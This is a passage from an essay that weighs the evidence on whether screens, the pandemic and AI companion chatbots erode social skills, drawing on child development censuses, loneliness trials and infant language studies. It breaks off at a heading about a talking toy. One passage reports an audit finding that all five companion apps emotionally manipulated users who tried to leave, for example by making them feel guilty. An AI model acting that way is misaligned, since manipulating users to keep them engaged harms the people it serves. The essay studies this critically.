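More encouragingly, the same census found that 53 percent of children were on track in all five areas in 2024, up from 51 percent in 2009, although the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Childhood development* (2025) also shows a fall from 55 percent in 2021. This measure is weak evidence about social skills because the other areas include language and general knowledge, where vulnerability fell between 2009 and 2018. A child whose only problem had been language could join the on-track group without any improvement in social skills.

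Drift in how teachers rate children could also have exaggerated the rise in 2024. Different teachers do the ratings each time, and the Mitchell Institute suggests that changes in their training, or greater awareness of children's behaviour, may have affected the results. After several years of news about children falling behind in the pandemic, teachers had probably started looking harder for signs of it.

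### American kindergartners from 2010 to 2023

American teachers used a similar questionnaire with the same five areas and also recorded a small decline in social competence. *COVID-19 Pandemic and the Developmental Health of Kindergarteners* (Perrigo, Morales and colleagues, 2025) covers ratings of 475,740 children in 18 states and Washington, DC. On a scale of 0 to 10, average social competence fell from 8.11 in 2010–15 to 8.05 in 2018–20 and 8.02 in 2021–23.

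The fall over the whole period is about 0.05 SD, enough to move an average child from the 50th percentile to the 48th. More than half of it came before the pandemic. Perrigo and colleagues warn that the slight fall between the last two periods may only reflect their very large sample, in which even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

The sample was large but did not represent the whole country. More than three-quarters of the children were from California and Texas, and districts chose when to join and leave. Florida's data stop before 2018, while Virginia's begin that year. To address this, Perrigo and colleagues compared each school with itself over time, but a typical school took part in only one or two years. Results were similar when they used only schools with repeated measurements.

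### The pandemic, poverty and screens

The pandemic is an obvious possible cause of the jump in Australia. Most of the children in the 2024 census were born in 2018 and 2019, so they were toddlers when playgroups closed and grandparents stayed away. The rise was also steeper in Victoria, whose capital, Melbourne, had the country's longest lockdowns. However, the 2021 census showed no national rise in social vulnerability, although those children had lived through 2020 just before starting school. Lack of contact with other children may do more harm at two than at four, but one state's figures don't prove that.

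In the United States, the pandemic seems to have hurt other abilities far more than social skills. Language and cognitive development fell by 0.25 SD between 2018–20 and 2021–23, more than ten times the fall in social competence. Teachers rated children's emotional maturity slightly higher, which Perrigo and colleagues suggest may be because children had to cope with stressed adults. In Australia, emotional maturity worsened more than any other area between 2021 and 2024. Although the years don't match exactly and the American gains were fading by 2023, a cause common to both countries, such as more time on tablets, would not by itself explain why emotional maturity improved in one and worsened in the other.

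Overall developmental vulnerability also rose among Canadian kindergartners after the pandemic began, according to *Neighborhood-level sociodemographics and kindergarten children's developmental vulnerability* (Reid-Westoby, Gaskin and colleagues, 2024), which compared about 294,000 children from before the pandemic with about 246,000 from after its onset. That measure combines all five areas of development, so the rise may not reflect weaker social skills.

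Children's development differs much more between rich and poor neighbourhoods than it has changed over time. In Australia, 61 percent of children in the least disadvantaged neighbourhoods were on track in every area of development in 2024, against 41 percent in the most disadvantaged. In the United States, 30 percent of kindergartners in the poorest neighbourhoods were vulnerable in at least one area of development, compared with 17 percent in better-off ones, according to UCLA Health's *Effects of poverty on childhood development seen in children*. But a gap that was always there can't explain a new decline unless families have become poorer or poverty does more harm than it used to. The Mitchell Institute mentions the rising cost of living as a possible cause, which is consistent with the deterioration in Australia's poorest neighbourhoods.

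Some alarming figures about young children don't measure change. The US Government Accountability Office's *K-12 Education* reported in November 2026 that fewer than half of kindergartners were ready for school in each of five states. These figures cover literacy and maths as well as social skills, and they describe a single point in time, so they don't show that earlier children were more ready.

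The evidence that screens are to blame is mostly circumstantial. The Mitchell Institute and Perrigo and colleagues both list screen time among the possible causes, but neither compared children with different amounts of it. Downey and Gibbs made that comparison and found a difference only among the heaviest users of games and social networks. AI assistants are an even less likely cause, because the American data end in 2023 and few of the five-year-olds in the 2024 census would have used ChatGPT regularly.

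The evidence from young children gives premise 3 little support. Ratings of their social skills held steady or rose for decades as screens became more common, and the recent declines are small and coincide with the pandemic. These ratings don't settle the question for teenagers and adults, whose time in conversation has fallen more.

### The cancelled study of the 2023–24 class

The US government had planned a study that could have repeated Downey and Gibbs's comparison with a newer generation. The Early Childhood Longitudinal Study, Kindergarten Class of 2023–24 (ECLS-K:2024) would have collected data in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2027. Parents and teachers were to rate the children's social skills, as in the earlier rounds. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Celebrating ECLS-K:2024* also describes new questions about digital devices at home.

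No results are available. The Department of Education ended the contract on 10 February 2025, which stopped data collection and the analysis of data already collected, according to Public Citizen's *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). Public Citizen, an advocacy group, represents two research organisations that are suing to restore this and other studies. The first file for researchers, covering the kindergarten year, had been due in early 2026. A federal judge let the lawsuit proceed in February 2026, but the study remained cancelled as of 1 September, when Public Citizen filed its *Combined Reply Memorandum in Further Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

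The kindergarten data would still be worth releasing, because they would show whether adults rate these children as less skilled than kindergartners in 1998 and 2010, and whether children with more devices at home do worse than classmates with fewer. The data could not cleanly separate the effects of the pandemic from those of screens, since this whole generation grew up with both. Losing the 2027 round matters more for the argument about AI, because it would have covered these children at about eight or nine, when some will be asking chatbots for help with homework and friendships.

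### Five days at a camp without screens

Premise 1 needs evidence that practice improves skill, and people often cite the summer camp experiment by Uhls and colleagues. The camp is almost certainly the one Turkle cited, but the researchers tested how well children read emotions, which is only one part of the empathy she spoke of.

Uhls and colleagues tested 51 sixth-graders, aged about twelve, from a public school in southern California before and after a five-day outdoor education camp. The children hiked and built emergency shelters together, without phones, televisions or computers. The researchers compared them with 54 sixth-graders from the same school who had an ordinary week of lessons and kept their devices. Both groups normally spent about four and a half hours a day outside school texting, watching television and playing video games.

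Besides the photographs of faces, the children watched short silent scenes and described what the characters were feeling. The campers improved significantly more than the other children on both tests, but the figures in *Did a five-day camp without digital devices really boost children's interpersonal skills?* (Jarrett, 2014) make this less impressive. On the faces test, the campers started with an average of 14 mistakes and the others with 9, and by the end of the week both groups made about the same number. On the silent scenes, the campers went from 26 to 31 percent correct, while the others stayed at 28 percent.

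The campers had therefore mostly caught up. A group that does unusually badly on Monday will often do better on Friday without any help, because bad luck or a bad mood seldom lasts. Jarrett suggests the campers may have been too excited about the trip to concentrate on the first test, and the other children may have been tired after a week of school.

Even if the improvement was real, being without phones may not have caused it. The camp also changed the children's surroundings, exercise, company and daily routine. Uhls and colleagues did not assign children to the groups at random. The campers came from the spring 2012 class and the others from the autumn 2012 class, so the time of year differed too. Jarrett also found no mention of whether the testers knew which children had been to camp. In the study's favour, the whole year group went, so the campers weren't just children who liked the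 idea of a week without a phone.

In a fairer test, researchers would send two groups of children to the same camp and let only one group keep its phones, to isolate the effect of the devices. They would also have to test the children again months later to learn whether the benefit lasts.

Uhls and colleagues cite other research that supports premise 1 more directly. Children who cooperated more with a sibling in their third year were better at naming emotions in their fourth, and their positive behaviour towards siblings still predicted a more advanced understanding of emotions at six. This fits the idea that children learn about feelings by dealing with people. But children who understand others well from an early age are probably also easier to play with, so their understanding may lead to the cooperation instead.

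### Practising with a chatbot

If practice with people builds social skill, practice with a chatbot that talks like a person might build some too. A user can rehearse an argument twenty times in an evening with a chatbot playing an angry neighbour. Such rehearsal may build confidence, as Denton and colleagues noted, but people who feel well prepared for a quarrel can still handle it badly.

To find out whether the skill carries over, researchers would need to test it in a conversation between people, because a better score from the chatbot would not be enough. They could randomly assign volunteers to rehearse with a chatbot, with another person or not at all. Observers who didn't know which group each volunteer was in could then rate each one in a disagreement with a stranger.

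*Is AI making us stupid?*, by Cash, Kelly and colleagues, reviews research on training memory, attention and other mental abilities. This research has generally found that people improve at the task they practise and not much else. Someone who rehearses conversations with a chatbot may likewise learn mainly how to handle a chatbot. The more the rehearsal resembles a real conversation, with a voice, interruptions and somebody who stays annoyed, the more likely the learning is to carry over.

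The chatbot's design probably matters too. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment in which high school students learned a new mathematical concept. One group could get full answers to the practice problems from an AI tool, and did better than students without AI during practice but worse on a later test taken without it. Another group used an AI tutor that probed what they knew and filled the gaps, and did no worse on the later test than students without AI.

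A chatbot that writes an apology for its user is the social equivalent of the answer-giving tool. A chatbot more like the tutor would ask why the other person might be hurt and leave the user to find the words. The maths result gives some reason to prefer the second kind, but not to expect much from it, because the tutor only avoided the harm and its students did no better than those who had worked without AI.

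Cash and colleagues also mention early evidence that people who use AI for feedback, or study its output as an example, later do better on their own. One of the studies they cite concerns writing, which is close to a social skill when the text is a message to a friend. But writing a message is very different from arguing face to face, when nobody has time to draft. Results from maths and writing can't show that people who practise with a chatbot get on better with each other.

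### Learned skills and basic abilities

Cash and colleagues distinguish skills from basic cognitive abilities. People learn skills, such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, through practice. They use basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, to learn and exercise many different skills. Cash and colleagues expect that people who hand a task over entirely to AI will lose the skill, or never acquire it, but think the basic abilities may be more resilient.

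Cash and colleagues have direct evidence for the loss of skill. Doctors who look for growths in the bowel found them in about 28.4 percent of patients before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool. In the three months afterwards, the doctors found growths in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without it. The argument about basic abilities is more indirect. Cash and colleagues reason that these abilities must be hard to change because training programmes rarely raise them.

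That inference is weaker than it looks, because an ability that is hard to raise might still be easy to damage. Height, for example, is hard to increase in adulthood, but a badly fed child will end up shorter. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that schooling seems to change basic abilities modestly, and they leave open what years of relying on AI might do, especially if they begin in early childhood.

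Their article is about thinking, but its distinction is similar to the one between social skills and basic social capacity. If it also applies to social life, a man who lets a chatbot word every apology for ten years may become bad at apologising, but he should still notice that his wife is upset and be able to learn to apologise again.

Social skills could be either more or less durable than arithmetic skills. Hardly anyone can avoid other people for a week, so most adults get some social practice whether they want it or not, whereas someone with a calculator can avoid long division for thirty years. But people can also lose social practice without handing a task to a machine. A teenager who stays in and watches videos instead of talking to someone misses practice in all the skills the conversation would have used, and that loss may be broader than the loss of a single task.

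The comparison is least reassuring for very young children. Adults have already developed basic social abilities, but infants learn language from people who talk with them. If they miss enough of that, they may lose more than a skill they can pick up later.

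## Whether the wish for human company protects social skills

Adults who already have social skills also have a reason to keep using them, which is that they want company. Many people regard this as a complete answer to the worry about AI. Set out in steps, it goes:

1. People need close ties with others.
2. The need drives them to seek company.
3. Finding company and keeping it exercises social skills.
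4. Social skills will therefore not die out, however good the machines become.

The psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary made the best-known case for the need to belong in a 1995 paper. They argued that people need frequent, mostly pleasant contact with a few others, in lasting relationships where each cares how the other is doing. They also thought that people with enough of these ties look less hard for new ones.

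Hardly anyone disputes that people need company, but the need doesn't determine how much they get. People presumably needed each other as much in 2019 as in 2005, yet the voice recordings suggest that they talked less. The argument is more plausible in a weaker form: the need stops contact from falling so far that social skills suffer.

### Kind words from a person or a machine

Experiments suggest that most people value comfort from a friend more than comfort from software, though the difference is smaller than one might expect. If people valued the two equally, the wish for human company might fade.

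*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received supportive replies about their own emotional situations. An AI system wrote the replies, but the researchers labelled some as coming from a person. People found the replies with the human label more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The label mattered most for replies that emphasised sharing the recipient's feelings and showing care.

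Since AI wrote the replies under both labels, the difference must come from what people believed about who wrote them. Participants also found a reply labeled as human less empathic when they suspected the writer had used AI. If friends begin to suspect each other of using chatbots to write condolences, messages between people will lose some of their value.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked participants to imagine situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. For each situation, participants picked a reply from one of two truthfully labelled decks, "human" or "AI". Across three studies, they picked the human deck 57 to 62 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had no preference.

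Yet they rated the AI replies higher, by almost a point on a seven-point scale in two of the studies. The human replies in those studies came from undergraduate research assistants who each responded to 20 situations, a workload that probably made their replies worse. In a third study, Wenger and colleagues used human replies that earlier researchers had selected for quality, some of them written by trained crisis responders, and the gap shrank to about a fifth of a point.

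A preference of around 60 percent is real but not overwhelming. The figure may be an underestimate, since someone with 20 picks will probably try both decks out of curiosity. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, finds that people prefer human empathy even when they rate AI empathy higher or have to wait for a human response. But *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a study in which people who knew the true source felt equally heard by AI and humans. The better wording of the AI replies seems to have made up for their being labeled as AI.

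The preference for people is also weaker among people attached to a companion chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close relative, while ChatGPT users ranked it below every human relationship. The Replika users had sought out a companion, so some may have had few close friends to begin with.

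*The Rise of AI Companions*, from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, estimates that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet interact socially with AI. The centre surveyed 1,000 of these users in May 2026, and 39 percent agreed that AI understands them better than most people do.

### Satisfying the need or dulling it

Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, told the Association for Psychological Science that she thinks of chatbots as potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving but should not replace better food. If the comparison holds, a chatbot could dull the wish for human company for a while without doing much to meet the need behind it, and could make people less likely to seek company.

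A chatbot that helps a lonely user may harm that user's social skills. If it cured loneliness, the user would be better off but would have less reason to meet people. If it did nothing for loneliness, the user would still want to find company. A chatbot could also dull loneliness just for an evening, when the user might otherwise have called a friend. The user would then miss the practice and still be lonely the next day.

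Chatbots do seem to relieve loneliness for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which De Freitas co-wrote, people who talked to an AI companion every day for a week were less lonely after the sessions than before them. Their loneliness also gradually fell over the week, but the researchers suggested that participants may have felt cared for by the study's daily check-ins. De Freitas now describes the relief as short-lived, because the benefit did not build up from one session to the next.

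Ruo-Ning Li, Dunn and their colleagues then compared texting a chatbot with texting a stranger. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. One group texted another first-year student on Discord, a messaging app. Another texted "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. All filled in a standard loneliness questionnaire before the study and again on day 15.

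Loneliness fell by about 9 percent among students who texted a person and by about 2 percent among those who texted the chatbot Sam, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in a journal, but chatting with Sam was no better at reducing loneliness. Both texting groups sent eight to ten messages a day, so the amount of chatting can't explain the difference between them.

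The comparison was not perfectly even. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the student pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, and that few students were very lonely to begin with. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. Sam also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well out of date. A newer model might do better, but a lack of warmth does not explain Sam's weaker results, since it already expressed more empathy than the students did.

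A third of the students in the human pairs swapped contact details at the end. A fellow student can invite you to a study group, which Sam, the chatbot, can't do. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the chance of an invitation is part of what people want from company, and a chatbot that can't offer it is a poorer substitute.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no sign that regular use of a companion chatbot reduces the desire for human company. The researchers randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which was measured with questions about belonging and satisfaction with relationships. On days 7 and 14, the Replika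 users wanted company more than the other group did, averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale against 1.5, but there was no difference by day 21.

With fewer than 80 people left in each group, the trial could easily have missed effects as small as those that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up general-purpose assistants. It also tested only ten minutes of use a day, whereas the 467 social users of AI in *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) spent an average of five and a half hours a week with their companion, or about 47 minutes a day. The trial is decent evidence that a few minutes with Replika won't make people give up on their friends, but it provides little evidence about someone who spends every evening with it.

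### Whether loneliness leads to chatbots or follows from them

Most of the evidence on heavier and longer use comes from surveys. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. Because they followed the same people, they could see whether loneliness or chatbot use tended to change first. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people took part and that 26 to 30 percent were using chatbots socially at any one time, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

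Emotional isolation and chatbot use each seem to lead to the other. People who felt more emotionally isolated than before tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who had increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size.

The evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots is stronger than the evidence that using chatbots makes people lonelier. The harmful effect appeared only on a single question about emotional isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, but using chatbots did not predict a later fall in connection. Dunn attributes this to a person's overall sense of connection being slow to change. That is reasonable, but a false positive on the single question would produce the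 same pattern. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

*Living with AI Companions*, published in September 2026, is the study that bears most directly on contact between people. It followed users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters that may act as friends, mentors or lovers. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Chatbot use that was one standard deviation more intensive was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person.

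The researchers interpret this as displacement, but they asked about time in company only at the second survey. Without an earlier figure, it is unclear whether these users had cut back on seeing people or had always seen few. People who spend little time with others have a good reason to try Character.AI, and Folk and Dunn's results suggest that this happens. About 63 percent of the original users were also missing from the second survey, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. The users who came back had been less happy than average at the start. The researchers corrected for such differences, but only those they had measured.

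A long randomised trial would give better evidence. Fang, Liu and colleagues ran one for four weeks with 981 people (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). They varied whether the chatbot used text or voice and whether the conversations were personal, and found that neither significantly affected loneliness or time spent with people. The heaviest users were lonelier and socialised less, but they chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy use may not have been the cause. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not compare using one with not using one.

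Sahandi and Banks sorted users into five groups by their bond with the AI, from those who treated it as a tool to those who felt deeply attached. The kind of bond accounted for 34 percent of the variation in how close and cared for people felt, but only 4 percent of the variation in loneliness, which fits the potato chip comparison. However, the most attached group, about one user in fifteen, was the least lonely. The chatbot may really satisfy the need for company in a few people, or people with full social lives may find it easy to be fond of a chatbot. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations.

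In 2025 Common Sense Media, a non-profit concerned with children and media, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers. According to De Freitas, 72 percent had tried an AI companion at least once. But Dazed reports that a large majority preferred talking to people, and only 6 percent spent more time with AI companions than with friends.

That supports the argument from demand, because most of these teenagers had tried AI companions and still preferred people. But 31 percent rated conversations with AI at least as satisfying as those with human friends, and a third had chosen an AI companion over a person to talk about something serious. Someone who generally prefers people may still choose to discuss a particular worry with a chatbot.

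### What a chatbot leaves unpractised

The need for company protects social skills only if people have to use those skills to satisfy it. Keeping a friend takes skill. You have to remember that she had a job interview, notice that she has gone quiet, and apologise when you turn up late. A friend who gets none of this will eventually stop calling, so people have a strong reason to learn.

A companion chatbot removes most of the reasons to use social skills. Users can take as long as they like to answer, so they get no practice at taking turns. In a text chat, they have no face to read. They don't need to ask whether the chatbot has had a bad day, and if it never disagrees with them, they never have to settle a quarrel with it.

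Li's experiment provides some direct evidence of this. The students expressed less empathy to Sam than other students did to their human partners, even though Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. They sent about as many messages but got less practice at comforting somebody. Li thinks this may also be why Sam did not relieve their loneliness, since people feel they matter when they can give support as well as receive it. The experiment lasted only two weeks, and the researchers did not test whether anyone had become worse at comforting people.

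People with plenty of friends may still not get practice at making up with them, because chatbots can also affect how people handle quarrels. Denton and colleagues cite research suggesting that a flattering AI system can make people less aware of their own part in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. In the survey of American companion users by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 53 percent said they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people.

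Some companion apps do appear to need something. De Freitas describes an audit of five major platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, such as making them feel guilty for neglecting the companion. De Freitas worries that users may give software the care they would otherwise give people. Caring for a chatbot is also poor practice for caring for people, because the user only has to stay. Helping a friend in distress takes skill in working out whether they want advice, a joke or an evening alone.

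Developers could build a chatbot that argues and acts offended. The user would get some practice from it, but could always close the app or switch to an easier character, which people can't do with a sister or a colleague.

Apart from any effect of AI, the need to belong that Baumeister and Leary describe is also limited because a few close ties can satisfy it. Someone with a loving spouse and two old friends may have all the belonging they want without ever talking to strangers. Mehl attributes part of the decline in talking to the loss of small exchanges with cashiers and passers-by, and a need for close ties gives people little reason to resume them. So the need probably protects the skills people use with close friends and family better than the skills they use with everyone else.

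### When other people stay in

Wanting company is not enough, because somebody else has to be free and willing too. Suppose that two neighbours are each available on 80 percent of evenings, and that one's plans don't depend on the other's. They can meet on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of evenings. If chatbots and television keep them in more often, so that each is available on only 60 percent of evenings, they can meet on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent. A 25 percent drop in each neighbour's availability therefore reduces their chances to meet by about 44 percent.

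Suppose that only one of them withdraws. The other is still available on 80 percent of evenings and wants company as much as ever, but can meet the neighbour on only 48 percent of evenings instead of 64. That person loses a quarter of the chances to meet without changing their own habits. Real neighbours make plans, so the loss would usually be smaller. The loss can be larger for groups. A five-a-side football match needs ten players, so if two stay at home, the other eight may not get a game.

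This is the most serious problem for the argument from demand, because contact could keep falling even if everyone wanted company as much as before. *Living with AI Companions* raises the same concern about whole communities, drawing on the political scientist Robert Putnam's work on how taking part in social life sustains trust. The researchers had no data on the friends and relatives of the people they surveyed. Trials like those of Li or Guingrich and Graziano can't measure the effect either, since hardly anyone around the participants has changed their habits.

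People who are short of company can look for each other, which supports the argument. Li's experiment suggests that bringing them together takes very little organising. The researchers paired up strangers and asked them to send each other one meaningful message a day, and a third of them chose to stay in touch. If people are short of company mostly because nobody has introduced them, a university or a housing association could do a lot about it cheaply. But somebody has to make the introductions, and opening an app will always be easier than starting a club.

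### Chatbots as a way back to company

Defenders of AI companions reply that without a chatbot, shy people would often talk to nobody. They argue that a chatbot eases shy people's anxiety until they feel able to face other people, and so adds to human contact instead of replacing it.

The best evidence that AI can lead people into human conversation comes from a 2026 experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn, which the Association for Psychological Science describes. They asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI system, while the rest used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Dunn thinks the main benefit was working out how to start. Starting is often the hardest part for a shy person, and the conversation that follows is practice with a human being even if AI helped bring it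 about.

Other evidence is weaker. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students with a wellness chatbot became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without one. The comparison group received nothing, so some of the benefit may have come simply from having a daily routine, as the journal in Li's experiment suggests. The Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* reports that 43 percent of American boys and 32 percent of American girls said chatbots can help build social skills. They may be right, but their opinions don't show whether their skills improved.

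Dunn suggests that AI companions could be more useful to isolated people, such as some of the elderly, than to students surrounded by possible friends. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* offers some support. In a sample from Guangzhou, China, people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, and the difference was larger among people with few human ties. But users who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. The researchers surveyed people only once, so they can't tell whether using AI affected loneliness.

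Shy users could also withdraw further from people. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* warns of a vicious circle in which people with few friends are drawn to AI companions, see even less of other people and become lonelier. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* proposes as a mechanism that steady support without pressure may make real encounters feel more uncomfortable by comparison.

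Both outcomes are plausible, and the chatbot's purpose probably affects which is more likely. The people in Maheshka's experiment used AI to prepare for a conversation with someone they already knew, and no longer needed it once they started talking. Companion apps mostly make money by keeping people engaged, as De Freitas points out, so their makers have little commercial reason to help users need them less.

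## What young children need from the people who raise them

A baby gets company without looking for it, because it would die if nobody fed and held it. The argument from caregiving starts from this fact:

1. Every child needs years of care from somebody.
2. Caring for a child means talking to it, touching it and responding to it.
3. The child learns the beginnings of social life from this care, and the adult stays in practice.
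4. Every generation therefore gets a grounding in social skills, however much time people spend on their phones.

If the argument is correct, premise 3 is false, at least for skills people learn early. The argument doesn't depend on anyone wanting company, because a parent who would rather watch television still has to get up when the baby cries.

Step 2, the claim that care has to come from people, is the weak point. It could mean that nothing else can provide that care, or only that people have always provided it so far. The claim about the past is true but not very reassuring, because machines can take over work that only people used to do, as they did with washing clothes.

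Dana Suskind, a physician who has written for parents about AI toys, takes the stronger view. Suskind calls the drive to bond with others "a biological imperative", and warns that children may come to attach to machines more easily than to one another. That warning assumes machines can take over some of the exchange between people, even if they do it badly, so a child can need that exchange with people and still not get it.

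Young children need responsive care as well as food and shelter. In Romania's state orphanages, many children survived for years with very little attention. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, randomly assigned 136 babies and toddlers from these orphanages either to foster families or to stay where they were. At four and a half, the fostered children had an average IQ of about 81, compared with 73 for the others.

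### How babies learn from being answered

Babies learn to talk partly by making noises and finding out what happens next. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, a review of research on early speech, describes an experiment with nine-month-olds who had begun to babble. Some babies heard their mother reply with a clear vowel or a simple word as soon as they babbled. Others heard recordings of their mother's replies that did not match the timing of their own sounds. Only the babies who got prompt replies changed their babbling to include the patterns in their mother's speech.

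Psychologists call a reply contingent when it depends on what the baby has just done. *Temporal Contingency Augments Attention to a Referent in a Word Learning Task* (Tsuji, Mazuka and Swingley) cites research linking contingent replies to more vocalising and to better learning of speech sounds. A baby who makes a sound, pauses and gets an answer is also practising an early form of taking turns in conversation.

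The best-known evidence that babies need a live partner comes from an experiment with Mandarin. Young babies can hear the differences between the sounds of all languages, but between six and twelve months they become much worse at telling apart sounds that their own language doesn't use. *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested whether a little contact with Mandarin would prevent this decline in nine-month-olds from English-speaking American homes.

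The babies came to the laboratory for twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks. Native Mandarin speakers sat about three feet away, read to them from picture books and played with puppets and a toy train, often making eye contact and using the babies' names. A control group had the same sessions in English. Afterwards the researchers played a repeating Mandarin consonant that sometimes changed to a similar one. Babies who turned their heads at the change saw a mechanical toy start up as a reward.

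On this test, where guessing would score 50 percent, babies who had heard Mandarin averaged 65.7 percent and the English group averaged 56.7 percent. The Mandarin group did about as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives.

Kuhl and colleagues then played other babies DVDs of the same speakers and materials, either as video or as sound alone. These babies heard about 50,000 Mandarin syllables, compared with 33,000 in the live sessions, but did no better than the babies who had heard only English.

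The groups were small, with only 10 babies completing the live Mandarin sessions, 15 the video sessions and 13 the audio sessions. About a third of the babies in the live experiment dropped out, compared with an eighth of those who had recordings, so the live group may have lost more of its restless babies. Babies also paid less attention to the recordings. On a five-point scale, observers rated their attention at about 3.5 for live speakers, 2.8 for video and 1.5 for sound alone. But poor attention doesn't seem to fully explain why babies didn't learn from the recordings, because they paid more attention to the video than to the sound alone and still learned nothing from it.

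*Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* mentions a similar case, in which deaf parents tried to teach their hearing children spoken English through television and failed. But babies can learn some things from recordings. According to *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception*, babies recovered the ability to tell apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and became sensitive to foreign musical rhythms from a CD playing at home. Even for speech, the person with the baby may not have to be the one teaching. Kuhl later worked on a study in which babies learned more from foreign-language videos when another baby was with them. She said in UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018) that a companion makes babies more alert and gives them a reason to learn.

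### Whether a responsive machine would do

Unlike a DVD, an AI system can respond to a baby. If the babies in Kuhl and colleagues' study failed to learn Mandarin from recordings because nobody responded to them, a responsive machine might succeed, but it would fail if they needed a human being. The study could not separate these explanations because its live speakers were both human and responsive.

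Some evidence suggests that responsiveness helps young children learn. Tsuji, Jincho and colleagues (2020) taught words to 36 Japanese one-year-olds using an animated character on a screen (*Communicative cues in the absence of a human interaction partner*). In one version, eye tracking let the character react to the baby and direct the baby's attention to the object it was naming. Babies learned the words better from this version than from one that did neither.

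So a machine can reproduce part of what makes a human teacher effective. But the researchers compared two versions of a machine and didn't compare either with a person, and learning which object a word refers to is a different task from learning the sounds of a language. An ordinary voice assistant would also miss many of the cues, because it can't see what a baby is looking at. The Mandarin experiment is good evidence against leaving a baby in front of recordings, but it can't show what a well-designed AI system could teach.

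With older children, researchers have compared AI and human partners directly, mostly in dialogic reading, in which the reader stops to ask questions about the story and responds to the child's answers. In *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children’s story comprehension via enhancing engagement*, Xu, Aubele and Vigil (2022) randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a picture book read by either an adult or a Google smart speaker. In each group, the reader also asked some of the children nine questions during the story.

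Children who were asked the questions understood the story better, by about 0.5 SD. It made no significant difference whether the reader was a person or a smart speaker. However, the person was a researcher following the same script as the speaker, whereas a parent could have dropped the script to talk about the child's own trip to the seaside. Xu and colleagues' use of one script made the comparison fair, but it took away much of the advantage a person has.

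Cheng, Yin and colleagues, in *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, got similar results with 148 children from poorer families in Beijing. The gain in comprehension, though, was for children whose language was already fairly good.

*Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* (2025) randomly assigned 67 children aged five to eight, who were learning English as a foreign language, to read an e-book with a parent or with an AI partner. Children who read with the AI partner understood the story better than those who read with a parent, and did about as well on vocabulary and retelling. But those who read with a parent showed more emotion and talked more about the story. Many of the parents probably did not speak the book's language fluently, which would have helped the AI partner's results in the comparison.

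Novelty may also have helped the machines. *Let robots tell stories* reports that a robot held children's attention better than a human instructor did, but a robot's stories would probably excite children less once they had heard many of them.

Lauren Girouard, a researcher at Harvard and the University of Michigan, told PBS News' *Helpful or harmful* (2026) that children can learn information from technology by preschool age, and these trials fit that claim. The facts of a story are codified knowledge, and a machine can deliver them. None of the trials tested whether children got better at dealing with people. J-PAL's *Chat2Learn-AI RCT* describes a planned six-month trial with 1,000 low-income American families that will measure children's language and the relationship between parent and child. Its results will be more relevant to the argument than another test of what children learned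 from a story.

### A talking toy called Gabbo

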